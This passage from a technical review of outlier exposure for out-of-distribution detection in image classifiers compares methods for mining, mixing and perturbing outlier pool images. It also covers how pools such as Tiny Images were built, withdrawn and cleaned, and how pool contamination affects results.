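ATOM, the full method, adds adversarial training. Before training on each batch, it changes the pixels of half the pool images by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, in the direction that most lowers the background-class probability. This prepares the network for outliers that someone has manipulated to look familiar.

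The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted, averaged over six test sets, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. All the networks are DenseNets, a common type of image classifier.

| Training | CIFAR-10: ordinary outliers | CIFAR-10: manipulated outliers | CIFAR-100: ordinary outliers | CIFAR-100: manipulated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, random images | 3.7 | 99.9 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
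| NTOM | 1.9 | 99.9 | 36.9 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial training, random images | 2.7 | 44.3 | 51.5 | 70.3 |
| ATOM | 1.7 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 38.7 |

The last two rows are the best test of mining because they differ only in how the images were picked. Mining helped in all four columns. NTOM differs from outlier exposure in both its loss and its images, so comparing the first two rows can't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the small differences on CIFAR-10 are the least reliable.

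They also varied $q$ in ATOM. These figures are for ordinary outliers.

| Share of hardest images skipped | House-number classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.2 | 44.4 |
| 12.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 |

The house-number classifier did best with the hardest images, probably because Tiny Images contains few house numbers. On CIFAR-100, skipping none of them was 17 points worse than skipping an eighth. Skipping too many also hurt on CIFAR-10, where the two highest settings did worse than random images, which gave 2.7%. Chen and colleagues chose the setting for its average over ordinary and manipulated images, so the CIFAR-100 result in the first table uses $q = 50\%$, although 12.5% worked better on ordinary outliers.

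The best setting also depends on the pool. With photographs from ImageNet-1K, shrunk and then cropped to 32 by 32 pixels, skipping nothing worked best for all three classifiers. With this pool, ATOM accepted 15.5% of ordinary outliers on CIFAR-100, less than half its rate with Tiny Images.

#### What mining costs

Mining and random sampling trained on the same number of pool images per epoch, but mining also had to score 400,000 candidates. By a common rule of thumb, training on an image takes about three times as much computation as scoring it. By this estimate, an epoch of NTOM takes as much computation as scoring 450,000 images for training, plus the 400,000 it actually scores, so random sampling could have trained for almost twice as many epochs with the same computation. Chen and colleagues did not give it those extra epochs. They call the overhead relatively low because scoring runs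 in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

ATOM took 21 hours to train, compared with 5 for outlier exposure. Most of the difference probably comes from adversarial training, since ACET, an older method that uses adversarial training but not mining, took 17 hours.

#### A simplified case

Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can work in a simple mathematical setting. The known images form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, and the detector accepts anything inside a ball. A small fraction $\nu$ of the pool lies on a shell just outside the cloud, an equal fraction consists of known images, and the rest is far away.

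The distant images fall outside any reasonable ball, so they don't help locate its centre, and the known images in the pool can even lead to the wrong centre. Mining first estimates the centre from labelled data, then keeps only the pool images within a certain range of distances from it. This removes most of the distant images and most of the known ones.

In one version of the problem, a detector trained without a pool needs on the order of $d^{3/4}$ labelled images, while one trained with mining needs about $\sqrt d$. For $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 images compared with 100. But the required pool size grows with $1/\nu^2$, so if useful images are ten times rarer, the pool must be a hundred times larger. The proof also assumes that distance separates the useful images from the known ones. Real images overlap more than that, as shown by how much the best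 $q$ for Tiny Images varies between classifiers.

### Weights and plausible boundaries

Li and Vasconcelos proposed a related method, background resampling, in 2020. It learns a weight for each pool image and uses the weights to choose a smaller training set. *DOS* groups it with Chen and colleagues' mining as a greedy strategy, because both favour the images on which the classifier is most confidently wrong.

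POEM, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids relying on a single estimate of the boundary between known images and outliers. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one at random, and picks the pool images nearest that model's boundary. This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling. Zhu, Yu and colleagues, in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, describe the score as $-|g(x)|$, where the drawn model gives image $x$ a probability of

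$$P(\text{outlier}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

An image with $g = 0$ has a 50% chance of being an outlier and gets the highest possible score. Images with $g = 3$ (95%) and $g = -3$ (5%) both score −3, so POEM skips both obvious outliers and images that the model confidently assigns to known classes. Another draw may put the boundary elsewhere and lead POEM to select different images.

Zhu and colleagues retested both strategies in 2023, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) included POEM in its comparison. The table gives the percentage of outliers that networks accepted after training with the energy loss, which lowers the overall level of the logits on pool images. "ImageNet crops" are the shrunken and cropped photographs described above.

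| Source | Known classes | Pool | Network | Random | Mining | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 18.2 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 27.9 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| *DOS* | CIFAR-100 | 300K Random Images | DenseNet | 37.7 | 84.7 | 55.7 |
| *DOS* | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet crops | DenseNet | 9.4 | – | 6.9 |
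| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet crops | DenseNet | 19.3 | – | 15.1 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, mining the pool for useful images made no clear difference. They fine-tuned for only ten epochs. Every method used the same number of pool images, so the comparison was fair in the amount of data, but it left out the computation needed to score the images. POEM's gain on CIFAR-100 was small but larger than the variation between runs. With the large pool of ImageNet crops, POEM did better than random sampling in both papers.

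Both strategies have their worst results in the third row. One likely cause is the small pool. Chen and colleagues scored 400,000 candidates per epoch, more than the 300,000 images in this pool, so mining may have picked mostly the same images each epoch. The POEM network also classified only 63.4% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, which suggests that something other than the choice of images went wrong in its training.

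### Avoiding near-copies

Picking the hardest images can fill a batch with images that are all hard for the same reason. Suppose the six candidates are four similar tractor photographs with background-class probabilities of 20%, 22%, 25% and 30%, a brick wall at 50%, and a cloud at 80%. A method that takes the three hardest would pick three tractors. DOS (diverse outlier sampling) groups the candidates into three sets of similar images, then takes the hardest from each, so it would pick a tractor, the wall and the cloud.

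DOS repeats this at every training step. It takes the network's features for a batch of candidates and scales each feature vector to length 1 so that differences in length don't distort the clusters. The k-means algorithm then forms as many clusters as there are labelled images in the batch, 64 in these experiments. DOS trains on the image with the lowest background-class probability in each cluster.

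The paper also divides 300K Random Images into six clusters and finds that greedy selection took nearly twice as many images from one cluster as from another.

The main results compare DOS with random sampling and mining under the same background-class loss. The figures are again the percentage of outliers accepted.

| Known classes | Pool | Network | Outlier exposure | Random, background class | Mining | DOS |
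|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300K Random Images | DenseNet-101 | 47.1 | 39.9 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet crops | DenseNet-101 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | The other 990 classes | DenseNet-121 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 52.6 | 20.7 |

Mining did worse than random sampling in every row, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. DOS did better than both, and its gains in the first two rows are much larger than the variation between its own runs. In the third row, it leads plain outlier exposure by three points, and the AUROCs are nearly equal at 96.8% and 96.7%.

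DOS's average improvement over random sampling did not hold on every test set. With 300K Random Images, DOS lowered the acceptance rate for resized LSUN scenes from 38.1% to 8.2%, but raised it for Places365 scenes from 54.9% to 59.6%. With the ImageNet crops, all four methods in the table accepted almost no resized LSUN or iSUN images, so they could not be ranked on those two test sets.

Clustering took 12% of each training step's time on CIFAR-100. Random sampling did not run for extra steps to make up the difference, but this probably matters little, because it was still far behind DOS after 100 epochs. On the ImageNet task, clustering took 4.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 on CIFAR-100. A faster clustering algorithm cut the ImageNet time to 0.05 seconds but raised the share of outliers accepted from 20.7% to 38.4%.

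### Mining when some classes are rare

The methods described so far assume that every known class has plenty of labelled images. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many images and most have few. The version of CIFAR-100 that researchers use for this problem has 500 images of its most common class and five of its rarest. A classifier trained on such data easily mistakes rare-class images for outliers and often assigns outliers to the common classes.

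Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, propose a selection method for this case. At each step, they draw three times as many random pool images as they need and score each by the total probability that the network gives to the rare classes. They sort the images by this score and split them into thirds. The top third resembles rare classes, the bottom third resembles common ones, and the middle third is neutral. They take equal numbers from each third for the first three quarters of training, and only neutral images after that.

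The first stage takes equal numbers of images from three equal parts of a random sample. This gives every image the same chance of selection, so the stage is random sampling with slightly more even batches. The method favors some images over others only in the last quarter.

With a ResNet-18 and 300K Random Images as the pool, adding this selection to the rest of Feng and colleagues' training raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 75.3%. The false-alarm rate at the threshold that caught 95% of outliers fell from 65.8% to 63.3%. The baseline used the same number of random images, but without the extra computation needed to score more candidates. Feng and colleagues also adjusted how strongly training separates each class from outliers, and their complete method reached an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 72.9% for outlier exposure. NTOM reached only 70.9%, so selecting hard images without regard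 to class size did not help here.

### Mixing pool images with known ones

Selection methods can't find images near the known classes if the pool has none. A second group of methods therefore alters pool images to cover a wider range.

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, blend a labelled image $x_{\text{in}}$ with a pool image $x_{\text{out}}$, and blend their targets in the same proportion:

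$$\tilde x = t\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-t)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde y = t\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-t)\,U$$

Here $y_{\text{in}}$ gives the correct class a probability of 1, $U$ is the uniform distribution, and training draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1. Suppose $t = 0.7$, the labelled image shows a truck and the pool image shows a wall. A pixel with brightness 200 in the truck image and 100 in the wall image becomes 170. With ten classes, the target is $0.7 + 0.3/10 = 73\%$ for truck and 3% for each other class. The method, MixOE, thus trains the classifier to become gradually less confident from known images to outliers. A second version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other.

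They designed MixOE for fine-grained tasks, where the known classes might be 150 or more car models or bird species and the near outliers are other models or species. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of four such tasks. For the pool, they used WebVision, a collection of web photographs, and removed everything related to the four subjects. The table shows the change in the percentage of outliers caught, compared with using an ordinary classifier's confidence. The MixOE results are for the version with pasted rectangles.

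| Known classes | Held-out classes: outlier exposure | Held-out classes: MixOE | Other subjects: outlier exposure | Other subjects: MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +8.0 | +27.6 | +28.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +12.8 | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +7.4 | +4.9 | +5.4 |
| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +29.3 | +23.2 |

Plain outlier exposure made detection of held-out classes slightly worse on all four tasks, while MixOE improved it. The extra computation can't explain the gain, since MixOE used half as many pool images per step.

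MixOE's advantage did not carry over to the CIFAR datasets. In the OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, its AUROC on near outliers for CIFAR-10 was six points lower than plain outlier exposure's. Yao and colleagues, using the ImageNet crops and a DenseNet, also found that MixOE did worse. It accepted 14.5% of outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.7% for outlier exposure, and 27.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.5%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the two methods were level on CIFAR-10, but MixOE was about eight points worse on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

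The targets may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues drew $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, so the average target confidence with ten classes was 55%, whereas outlier exposure would have trained every pool image toward 10%. A network trained on few unmixed outliers is pushed less toward low confidence on them. That drawback may be worth accepting when the outliers are unfamiliar birds in a bird classifier, but not when they are house numbers.

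### Mixing pool images with each other

Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, blends two pool images and treats the result as another outlier. They argue that a mixture of, say, a bottle and a fern belongs to neither class, so mixing adds new kinds of outlier to a limited pool.

The method favours whichever image the network finds harder. Let $S_i$ and $S_j$ be scores that are higher for images that look more in-distribution, and let $T$ be a fixed temperature. The first image's average share of the mixture is

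$$a_i = \frac{e^{S_i/T}}{e^{S_i/T}+e^{S_j/T}}$$

If $S_i/T$ is 2 and $S_j/T$ is 1, this share is 73%. The actual proportion varies randomly around that average.

With a DenseNet and the ImageNet crops, unaltered outliers gave acceptance rates of 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 16.3% on CIFAR-100. Mixing in random proportions lowered these to 4.0% and 12.6%, and diverseMix lowered them to 1.9% and 8.5%. Changing the images without mixing their content was less useful. Random colour changes, for instance, raised the rates to 8.8% and 24.4%. DiverseMix has to score every pool image before mixing it, and the simpler methods did not get extra training to match.

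On 200 ImageNet classes, with the other 800 as the pool, diverseMix helped with far outliers but not near ones. It accepted 48.6% of far outliers, compared with 55.0% for outlier exposure, and 59.8% of near outliers, compared with 59.1%. The word "provably" in the paper's title refers only to an upper limit on the error.

### Pushing outliers toward the boundary

Zhu and colleagues' method, DivOE (diversified outlier exposure), makes pool images harder by changing their pixels. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the uniform penalty:

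$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(U; f(x))\big)$$

DivOE takes five such steps and keeps every pixel within 0.05 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. These steps make the classifier more confident about the altered image, and training then pushes its prediction back toward uniform. The method is similar to ATOM's adversarial training, but it is meant to improve detection of ordinary outliers.

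Only half the pool images in each batch go through this process, and that proportion turned out to matter. The table shows the percentage of outliers that a Wide ResNet accepted after fine-tuning with Tiny ImageNet as the pool.

| Pool images altered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outlier exposure) | 13.8 | 27.7 |
| Half | 11.7 | 24.8 |
| All | 22.1 | 43.2 |

Altering every image was much worse than altering none, which is further evidence that training needs easy outliers alongside hard ones. Altering half the images also improved results with the energy loss, mining and POEM by one to three points each.

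DivOE used as many pool images as outlier exposure but more than twice the computation. Each batch has 128 labelled and 128 pool images, and DivOE takes five steps on 64 of the pool images, which adds 320 passes through the network to the usual 256. Zhu and colleagues do not report how outlier exposure performs with that much more training. In Yao and colleagues' retest, DivOE still accepted slightly fewer outliers than outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 (18.9% against 19.5%), but it accepted more on CIFAR-10 (11.4% against 9.7%).

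## How is the pool built and cleaned?

Images that a classifier finds hard to reject are useful only if they are outliers. Some of them show known classes. If trucks are a known class, for example, the classifier may be trained to be sure about one photograph of a truck and unsure about another. Large pools always contain some images of known classes, because nobody checks every image.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

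The first pool for CIFAR classifiers came from an enormous collection of pictures that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman published in 2008. In *80 million tiny images*, they used the collection to study how well a computer could recognise objects and scenes simply by finding similar pictures.

The pool starts from all 75,846 non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Each noun was looked up in seven image search engines, with a limit of 3,000 images per noun. Eight months of downloading produced 97,245,098 images. Removing blank images and repeats under the same noun left 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns, an average of 1,056 per noun.

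They could not store so many full-size photographs, so they shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. Even at this size, the collection filled 760 gigabytes. When they showed people colour photographs of scenes at this size, recognition was only 7% worse than at full resolution.

Torralba and colleagues took two shortcuts that make the collection harder to clean. They removed repeats only within each noun, so a photograph that came up for both "dog" and "puppy" is in the collection twice. They also accepted whatever the search engines returned, including many pictures that have nothing to do with their noun.

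CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both samples from Tiny Images, so an uncleaned copy of Tiny Images contains every image on which a CIFAR classifier trains. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all images that appear in either dataset and used the rest as their pool. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this removes from the pool both the images it is trained to classify and the CIFAR-100 images used as test outliers.

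#### Withdrawal

In June 2020, Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, and Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at UnifyID, published an audit of large image datasets. VentureBeat reported that Tiny Images had nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, labels such as "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts without consent. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, says Tiny Images was withdrawn as a direct result of the audit.

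The creators took the collection offline, apologised, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In their statement, which The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they blamed the automatic use of WordNet's nouns. They said they would not repair the collection because it was too large to inspect and people have trouble recognising what such small images show, so even a manual check could not guarantee that every offensive picture was gone. For the same reasons, a manual check could not guarantee that every dog or truck was gone from the pool.

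### The pools that replaced it

In the code repository for the original outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a smaller alternative called 300K Random Images, which contains about 0.4% of the original collection. They removed images that belong to CIFAR classes, images that belong to the scene classes of Places or LSUN, and images with what they call divisive metadata. They removed the scenes because Places and LSUN serve as test outliers. They do not explain in the repository how they identified the images to remove.

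The subset is still part of the withdrawn collection, whose creators wanted existing copies deleted. A filter on metadata also can't catch an offensive picture that a search engine returned for a harmless word. The subset has nevertheless become one of the standard pools in recent work:

- 300K Random Images is common for CIFAR classifiers. Lei and colleagues chose it because of the withdrawal, and Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, use it too.
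- Tiny ImageNet is the pool for CIFAR-10 in the November 2026 experiments of Shen and colleagues.
- Downsampled ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet-1K photographs. The "ImageNet crops" in the previous section are pieces of such images. Tiny ImageNet differs in that its makers cropped each photograph around the labelled object.
- Held-out ImageNet classes, often 800 of them, serve classifiers that learn 100 or 200 other ImageNet classes.
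- ImageNet-21K-P, a trimmed version of the full ImageNet, is the pool that Shen and colleagues use for a classifier of all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

ImageNet's labels are much more reliable than those of Tiny Images, but its classes overlap with CIFAR's. For example, CIFAR-10 has a dog class, and more than 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K are dog breeds. Unless someone removes them, dogs make up over a tenth of a downsampled ImageNet pool.

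Researchers disagree on whether Tiny ImageNet counts as an outlier pool for CIFAR-10. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) treats it as a mixture of known-class images and outliers that the training method has to separate.

### Copies, near-copies and other pictures of a known class

Cleaning a pool involves three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well can fail completely at the others.

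The easiest way to clean the pool is to remove exact copies of labelled images. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of an image's pixel values, for every labelled image and stores the hashes in a table. It then computes the hash of each pool image and deletes the image if its hash is in the table. One pass through the pool is enough, even for 79 million images. This also removes copies filed under a second noun, which would remain if CIFAR images were deleted by their position in the collection. But changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the method misses a copy that is slightly brighter or shifted by one pixel.

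#### Near-copies

A study of duplicates between CIFAR's own training and test images shows how much exact matching can miss. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network on the training images, scaled its feature vectors to length 1, and used them to find the nearest training image for every test image. The features change little when an image is shifted or otherwise altered, because the network was trained on images altered in these ways.

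They did not rely on distance alone, because a simple cut-off would have produced many false matches. One person looked at the pairs in order of increasing distance, along with a picture of the pixel differences, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The annotator sorted the pairs into four categories:

- Exact duplicate: almost all pixels are approximately the same.
- Near-duplicate: both images come from the same camera shot, but someone has changed the colour, position or scale.
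- Very similar: the images have different content, but the difference is visible only on a second look.
- Different: everything else.

The first three categories count as duplicates in the results below.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Further duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total as a share of the 10,000 test images | 3.25% | 9.95% |

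Most of these were near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a hash would have found none of its 325 cases. Barz and Denzler also mention an earlier study by Recht and colleagues that put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%, so the count depends a good deal on the search method and on how similar two images must be to qualify as duplicates.

Near-copies matter because networks treat them almost like the originals. A ResNet-110 mislabelled 5.3% of all CIFAR-10 test images, but none of those with a duplicate in the training set. On CIFAR-100, it mislabelled 26.1% of all test images and 2.9% of those with a duplicate. If the pool contains a near-copy of a training image, the classifier gets two contradictory targets for effectively the same picture.

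Nobody has published a comparable count for Tiny Images as a pool. Checking 50,000 labelled images against all 79 million would take about four trillion comparisons, some 8,000 times as many as Barz and Denzler needed. Reviewing the matches by eye would be harder than running the comparisons, which computers can manage. Torralba and colleagues searched the whole collection in 2008 by describing each image with 19 numbers instead of its 3,072 pixel values.

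False matches do less harm in a pool than in a test set, because 50,000 random images from Tiny Images work almost as well as the full collection. A cautious researcher could therefore delete everything within a generous distance of the labelled images and skip the human check. However, this would also delete genuine outliers that resemble the known classes, which are often the most useful ones.

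#### Different pictures of a known class

Hashes and duplicate searches find copies, so they miss a new photograph of a cat. The usual way to remove such images is by class name. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "Abyssinian cat" below "cat", so removing cats means deleting every image filed under "cat" or any noun below it.

This method depends on how accurately the labels describe the images. A photo of a cat asleep on a sofa may be filed under "sofa". A search for "crane" returns both birds and machinery, so deleting the noun removes the machinery too, while keeping it leaves birds in the pool. When Torralba and colleagues checked the search results for 78 kinds of animal by hand, accuracy varied widely between the seven search engines.

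ImageNet's labels have a milder version of this problem. In the pool for the Places365 classifier, a photograph labeled as an appliance may also show the kitchen around it, and kitchens are among the scenes the classifier is trained to recognize.

Cleaning by class also requires deciding where each class ends. CIFAR-10 has a truck class that excludes pickup trucks, and CIFAR-100 has a class for them. Researchers who use CIFAR-100 as test outliers count it as an error when a CIFAR-10 classifier accepts a pickup, even though a pickup is a truck in ordinary English. Drawings raise a similar question. CIFAR-10's labellers left out cartoons and line drawings, so a cartoon dog remains in Tiny Images under "dog", a known class, although nothing like it appears in the labelled data.

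### How much harm should contamination do?

The formula for the ideal classifier gives a first estimate. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pool follows the same distribution as the labelled images, and the rest consists of outliers with density $q(x)$:

$$p_{\text{out}}(x) = \varepsilon\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q(x)$$

Take an unambiguous image of a known class, in a region where $q(x)$ is zero. Substituting into the formula and cancelling $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives an ideal confidence of

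$$\frac{1 + \lambda\varepsilon/K}{1 + \lambda\varepsilon}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten classes, this is 0.96 if a tenth of the pool is contaminated and 0.82 if half is. It would be 0.70 even if the pool contained only known-class images.

Copies of CIFAR-10 images barely affect the ideal confidence. All 60,000 of them make up less than 0.08% of Tiny Images and would lower it only to 0.9997. Other pictures of the known classes are probably much more common. If 1,000 of the 75,062 nouns named kinds of aeroplane, bird, dog and so on, they would contribute about 1.3% of the collection and lower the ideal confidence only to 0.994.

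Mining changes this because it selects the hardest images. Chen and colleagues scored 400,000 images per epoch. A random sample of that size from the uncleaned collection would include about 300 CIFAR-10 images, and nearly all of them would rank among the hardest for the network.

Detection depends on how images rank, so lower confidence doesn't necessarily make it worse. In regions that contain only outliers, the ideal confidence stays at 0.10 however contaminated the pool is, and a threshold can still easily separate 0.10 from 0.82. If the known images are unambiguous and the two groups don't overlap, contamination shouldn't harm the ideal detector.

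Harm appears when some known images are ambiguous and some outliers resemble known classes. We can apply the same formula to one image of each kind. One comes from a region where $q$ is ten times as dense as the labelled data, so it is probably an outlier, but it clearly looks like one class. The other is a known image that could equally well be a cat or a dog.

| Contamination | Probable outlier | Ambiguous pet |
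|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.37 |

With a clean pool, the classifier gives the outlier the lower confidence, as it should. Heavy contamination reverses the order because the pool then contains few real outliers to teach the classifier low confidence on them. The formula therefore predicts that contamination does more harm on a task with many ambiguous images, such as CIFAR-100, than on CIFAR-10.

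### Experiments with deliberately contaminated pools

Two papers from December 2024 contaminated a pool on purpose. Both split the CIFAR training images in half, used one half as labelled data, and mixed images from the other half into the pool without their labels. The contaminating images were therefore new pictures of the known classes, in the same style as the labelled ones.

Fukuda and Aizawa took their clean outliers from 300K Random Images. They fine-tuned a Wide ResNet for 50 epochs and averaged the results of five runs. Each training step used 128 pool images, with a fixed ratio of known images to outliers. Lei and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the source of outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the pool at 50,000 images in total. Both groups tested on six sets of outliers. They scored images by the level or size of the logits, so the ideal confidence in the table is only a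 guide. The other columns give the AUROC of plain outlier exposure.

| Contamination | Ideal confidence, ten classes | CIFAR-10, with 300K Random Images | CIFAR-100, with 300K Random Images | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 0.98 | – | – | 95.6 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 98.8 | 89.4 | 95.0 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 98.7 | 88.0 | – |
| 30% | 0.88 | – | – | 92.6 |
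| 50% | 0.82 | 98.3 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 95.6 | 74.6 | – |
| 95% | 0.71 | 92.2 | 71.9 | – |
| No pool | – | 91.8 | 79.5 | 89.8 |

With 300K Random Images as the source, a CIFAR-10 classifier can still detect outliers when much of the pool is contaminated with images that aren't outliers. When a tenth of the pool was contaminated, the FPR95 rose only from 4.3% to 4.6%, and when half was, it rose to 6.6%. Even when only 5% of the pool images were outliers, detection was slightly better than with no pool.

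Contamination lowered AUROC more on CIFAR-100, as the formula predicts. At 90% contamination, AUROC was five points below that of a classifier trained without a pool, but at 50% it was still clearly higher.

These results understate how robust the method would be if known images were added to the pool without removing outliers. In the experiment, known images replaced outliers, so at 95% contamination only about six of the 128 pool images in each step were outliers. Some of the decline may come from having so few outliers.

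Lei and colleagues found that contamination did much more harm. Contaminating 10% of the pool raised the share of outliers accepted from 18.0% to 25.5%, and contaminating 30% raised it to 37.7%. With half the pool contaminated, the AUROC was hardly better than without a pool, and classification accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.0%. The classifier trained without a pool reached 91.4%, so outlier exposure did more harm than good at that level of contamination.

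The outliers are the most obvious reason for the difference. CIFAR-100 has fewer images and fewer kinds of image, and many look like CIFAR-10 classes. The training schedules and scores may also differ enough to matter. Another test by Fukuda and Aizawa suggests that the size of the pool matters. With a fixed pool of 25,000 known images and 25,000 outliers, the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 9.0%, compared with 6.6% when the outliers came from all 300,000 images at the same level of contamination.

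Looking for harder images in that smaller pool did not help. Li and Vasconcelos's background resampling gave 8.8% on CIFAR-10, and DivOE gave 9.2%. Both were slightly worse than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. This fits the concern that such methods put more weight on known-class images.

### Penalties that go easy on confident images

The uniform penalty has the strongest effect on the images the classifier is most confident about, and in a contaminated pool these include real images of the known classes. Both papers propose a penalty that reduces this effect.

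Fukuda and Aizawa start from a series for the logarithm in the uniform penalty:

$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

Their method, TaylorOE, keeps only the first $t$ terms. Unlike the logarithm, the shortened sum has an upper limit, $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1t$, which is about 4.0 for $t = 30$. The very small probabilities that a confident prediction gives to the other classes therefore stop dominating the penalty. (The paper prints $n!$ where the series needs $n$. With $n!$ the later terms would be negligible and the choice of $t$ would make no difference in the range they tried, yet their results depend on $t$, so the error is probably only in the text.)

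Lei and colleagues' method, MVOL, changes each class's target to its current probability, up to a fixed cap. Only classes with probabilities above the cap get a target lower than their current probability.

Two ten-class predictions show how similar the effects are. The first is for the brick wall from earlier, with a probability of 91% for "truck" and 1% for each other class. The second is for a real truck that has ended up in the pool, with 99.91% for "truck" and 0.01% for each other class. The table gives the gradient on the truck logit, with $t = 30$ for TaylorOE and an invented cap of 0.1 for MVOL.

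| Pool image | Uniform penalty | TaylorOE | MVOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick wall | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Real truck | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The uniform penalty pushes harder on the truck than on the wall, but either new penalty pushes roughly 80 to 90 times harder on the wall than on the truck.

When 90% of the pool was contaminated, TaylorOE lowered the FPR95 from 16.8% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.0% to 50.9% on CIFAR-100. When contamination rose from zero to half the pool, MVOL's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.2% to 95.2%, while that of outlier exposure fell by more than six points.

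On CIFAR-100, however, TaylorOE also beat the uniform penalty when the pool was clean, with an FPR95 of 41.5% against 50.1%, so part of its advantage on CIFAR-100 must come from something other than tolerance of contamination. On CIFAR-10 with a clean pool, the two methods performed equally.

Both papers compare their methods with WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced in 2022 for pools that contain an unknown share of known images. WOODS trains the detector to reject the pool while limiting how many labelled images it may reject. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, its AUROC stayed at about 96% at every level of contamination. In Fukuda and Aizawa's experiment, its FPR95 at 90% contamination was 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and 59.9% on CIFAR-100, better than outlier exposure but worse than TaylorOE.

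TaylorOE needs the right number of terms, $t$, which depends on how contaminated the pool is, and the user doesn't know that. On CIFAR-10, with iSUN as the test outliers, the best $t$ was 20 at 90% contamination and 30 at 50%. On CIFAR-100 it was 300, the largest value tried.

Neither penalty distinguishes a real truck from an outlier that the classifier confidently mistakes for a truck. The classifier makes the same prediction for both images, so both get almost no correction, even though outlier exposure should correct the second. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect that this is why combining TaylorOE with DivOE did not consistently help, since DivOE is designed to produce outliers that the classifier confidently misclassifies.

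### Sorting a mixed pool during training

The classifier can also clean the pool as it learns. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) set up a benchmark for this, in which a classifier trains on labelled CIFAR images and an unlabelled pool, Tiny ImageNet, that contains both known classes and outliers. The benchmark also sorts test images by what they show, so a dog in a set of supposed outliers counts as in-distribution for CIFAR-10.

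Early methods for this benchmark group all the training images into clusters. If labelled images of one class make up a large enough share of a cluster, every pool image in it gets that label. They treat the remaining pool images as outliers, including any known-class images that were put in the wrong cluster.

In December 2025, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* added a third option, which is to leave out doubtful images. Its method, PSA, works as follows on CIFAR-10.

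1. Train a ResNet-18 on the labelled images alone for 30 epochs.
2. Score every labelled image by the negative of its energy, so that familiar images score high. Record the scores at the 30th and 90th percentiles.
3. In each later epoch, score the pool images. Those above the upper mark join the labelled data under the class the network predicts, and those below the lower mark serve as outliers for the uniform penalty. The rest sit out the epoch.
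4. After 200 epochs, train again with the final assignment.

Suppose the two marks are at 8 and 12. A pool image that scores 13 gets a class label, one that scores 5 becomes an outlier, and one that scores 10 is set aside.

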